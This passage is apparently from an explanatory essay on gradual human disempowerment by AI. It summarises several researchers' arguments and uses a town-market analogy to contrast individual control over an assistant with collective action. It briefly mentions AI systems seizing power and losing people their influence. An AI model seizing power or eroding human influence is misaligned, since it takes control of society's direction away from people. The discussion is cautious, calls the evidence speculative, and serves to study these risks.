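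Supermarkets have had this effect without AI. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI could take it much further. In Sharma and colleagues' summary, AI may gradually outcompete people in the work that keeps the economy and culture running. The economy and culture would then depend less on people, who would find it harder to keep them in line with human values. Chin and colleagues note that the argument also covers states.

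Bales distinguishes two kinds of loss. People are incapacitated if they can no longer build good lives, for example because they can't get food or form friendships. They are disenfranchised if they no longer have any influence over the direction of civilisation. The townspeople could have cheap food, good health and plenty of friends, and still have no say in what happens to their town. Bales is mainly concerned with AI systems that seize power, and thinks the case for expecting the most radical outcomes is speculative. But Bales also mentions that people could lose their influence without any seizure of power, if AI spreads into so many areas that they can no longer understand the world well enough to shape it.

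There is little evidence yet on whether many individual losses of autonomy could add up to wider harm to society. Bengio and colleagues call the idea "highly speculative" and say that researchers lack methods to measure such an effect.

If it did happen, being able to correct or stop her own assistant would do little to protect a resident. If she switched it off and shopped at the market herself, that alone would not keep the market open. The residents would have to act together, for instance by electing a council that lowered the stallholders' rents, and that would work only if the council still depended on their votes.
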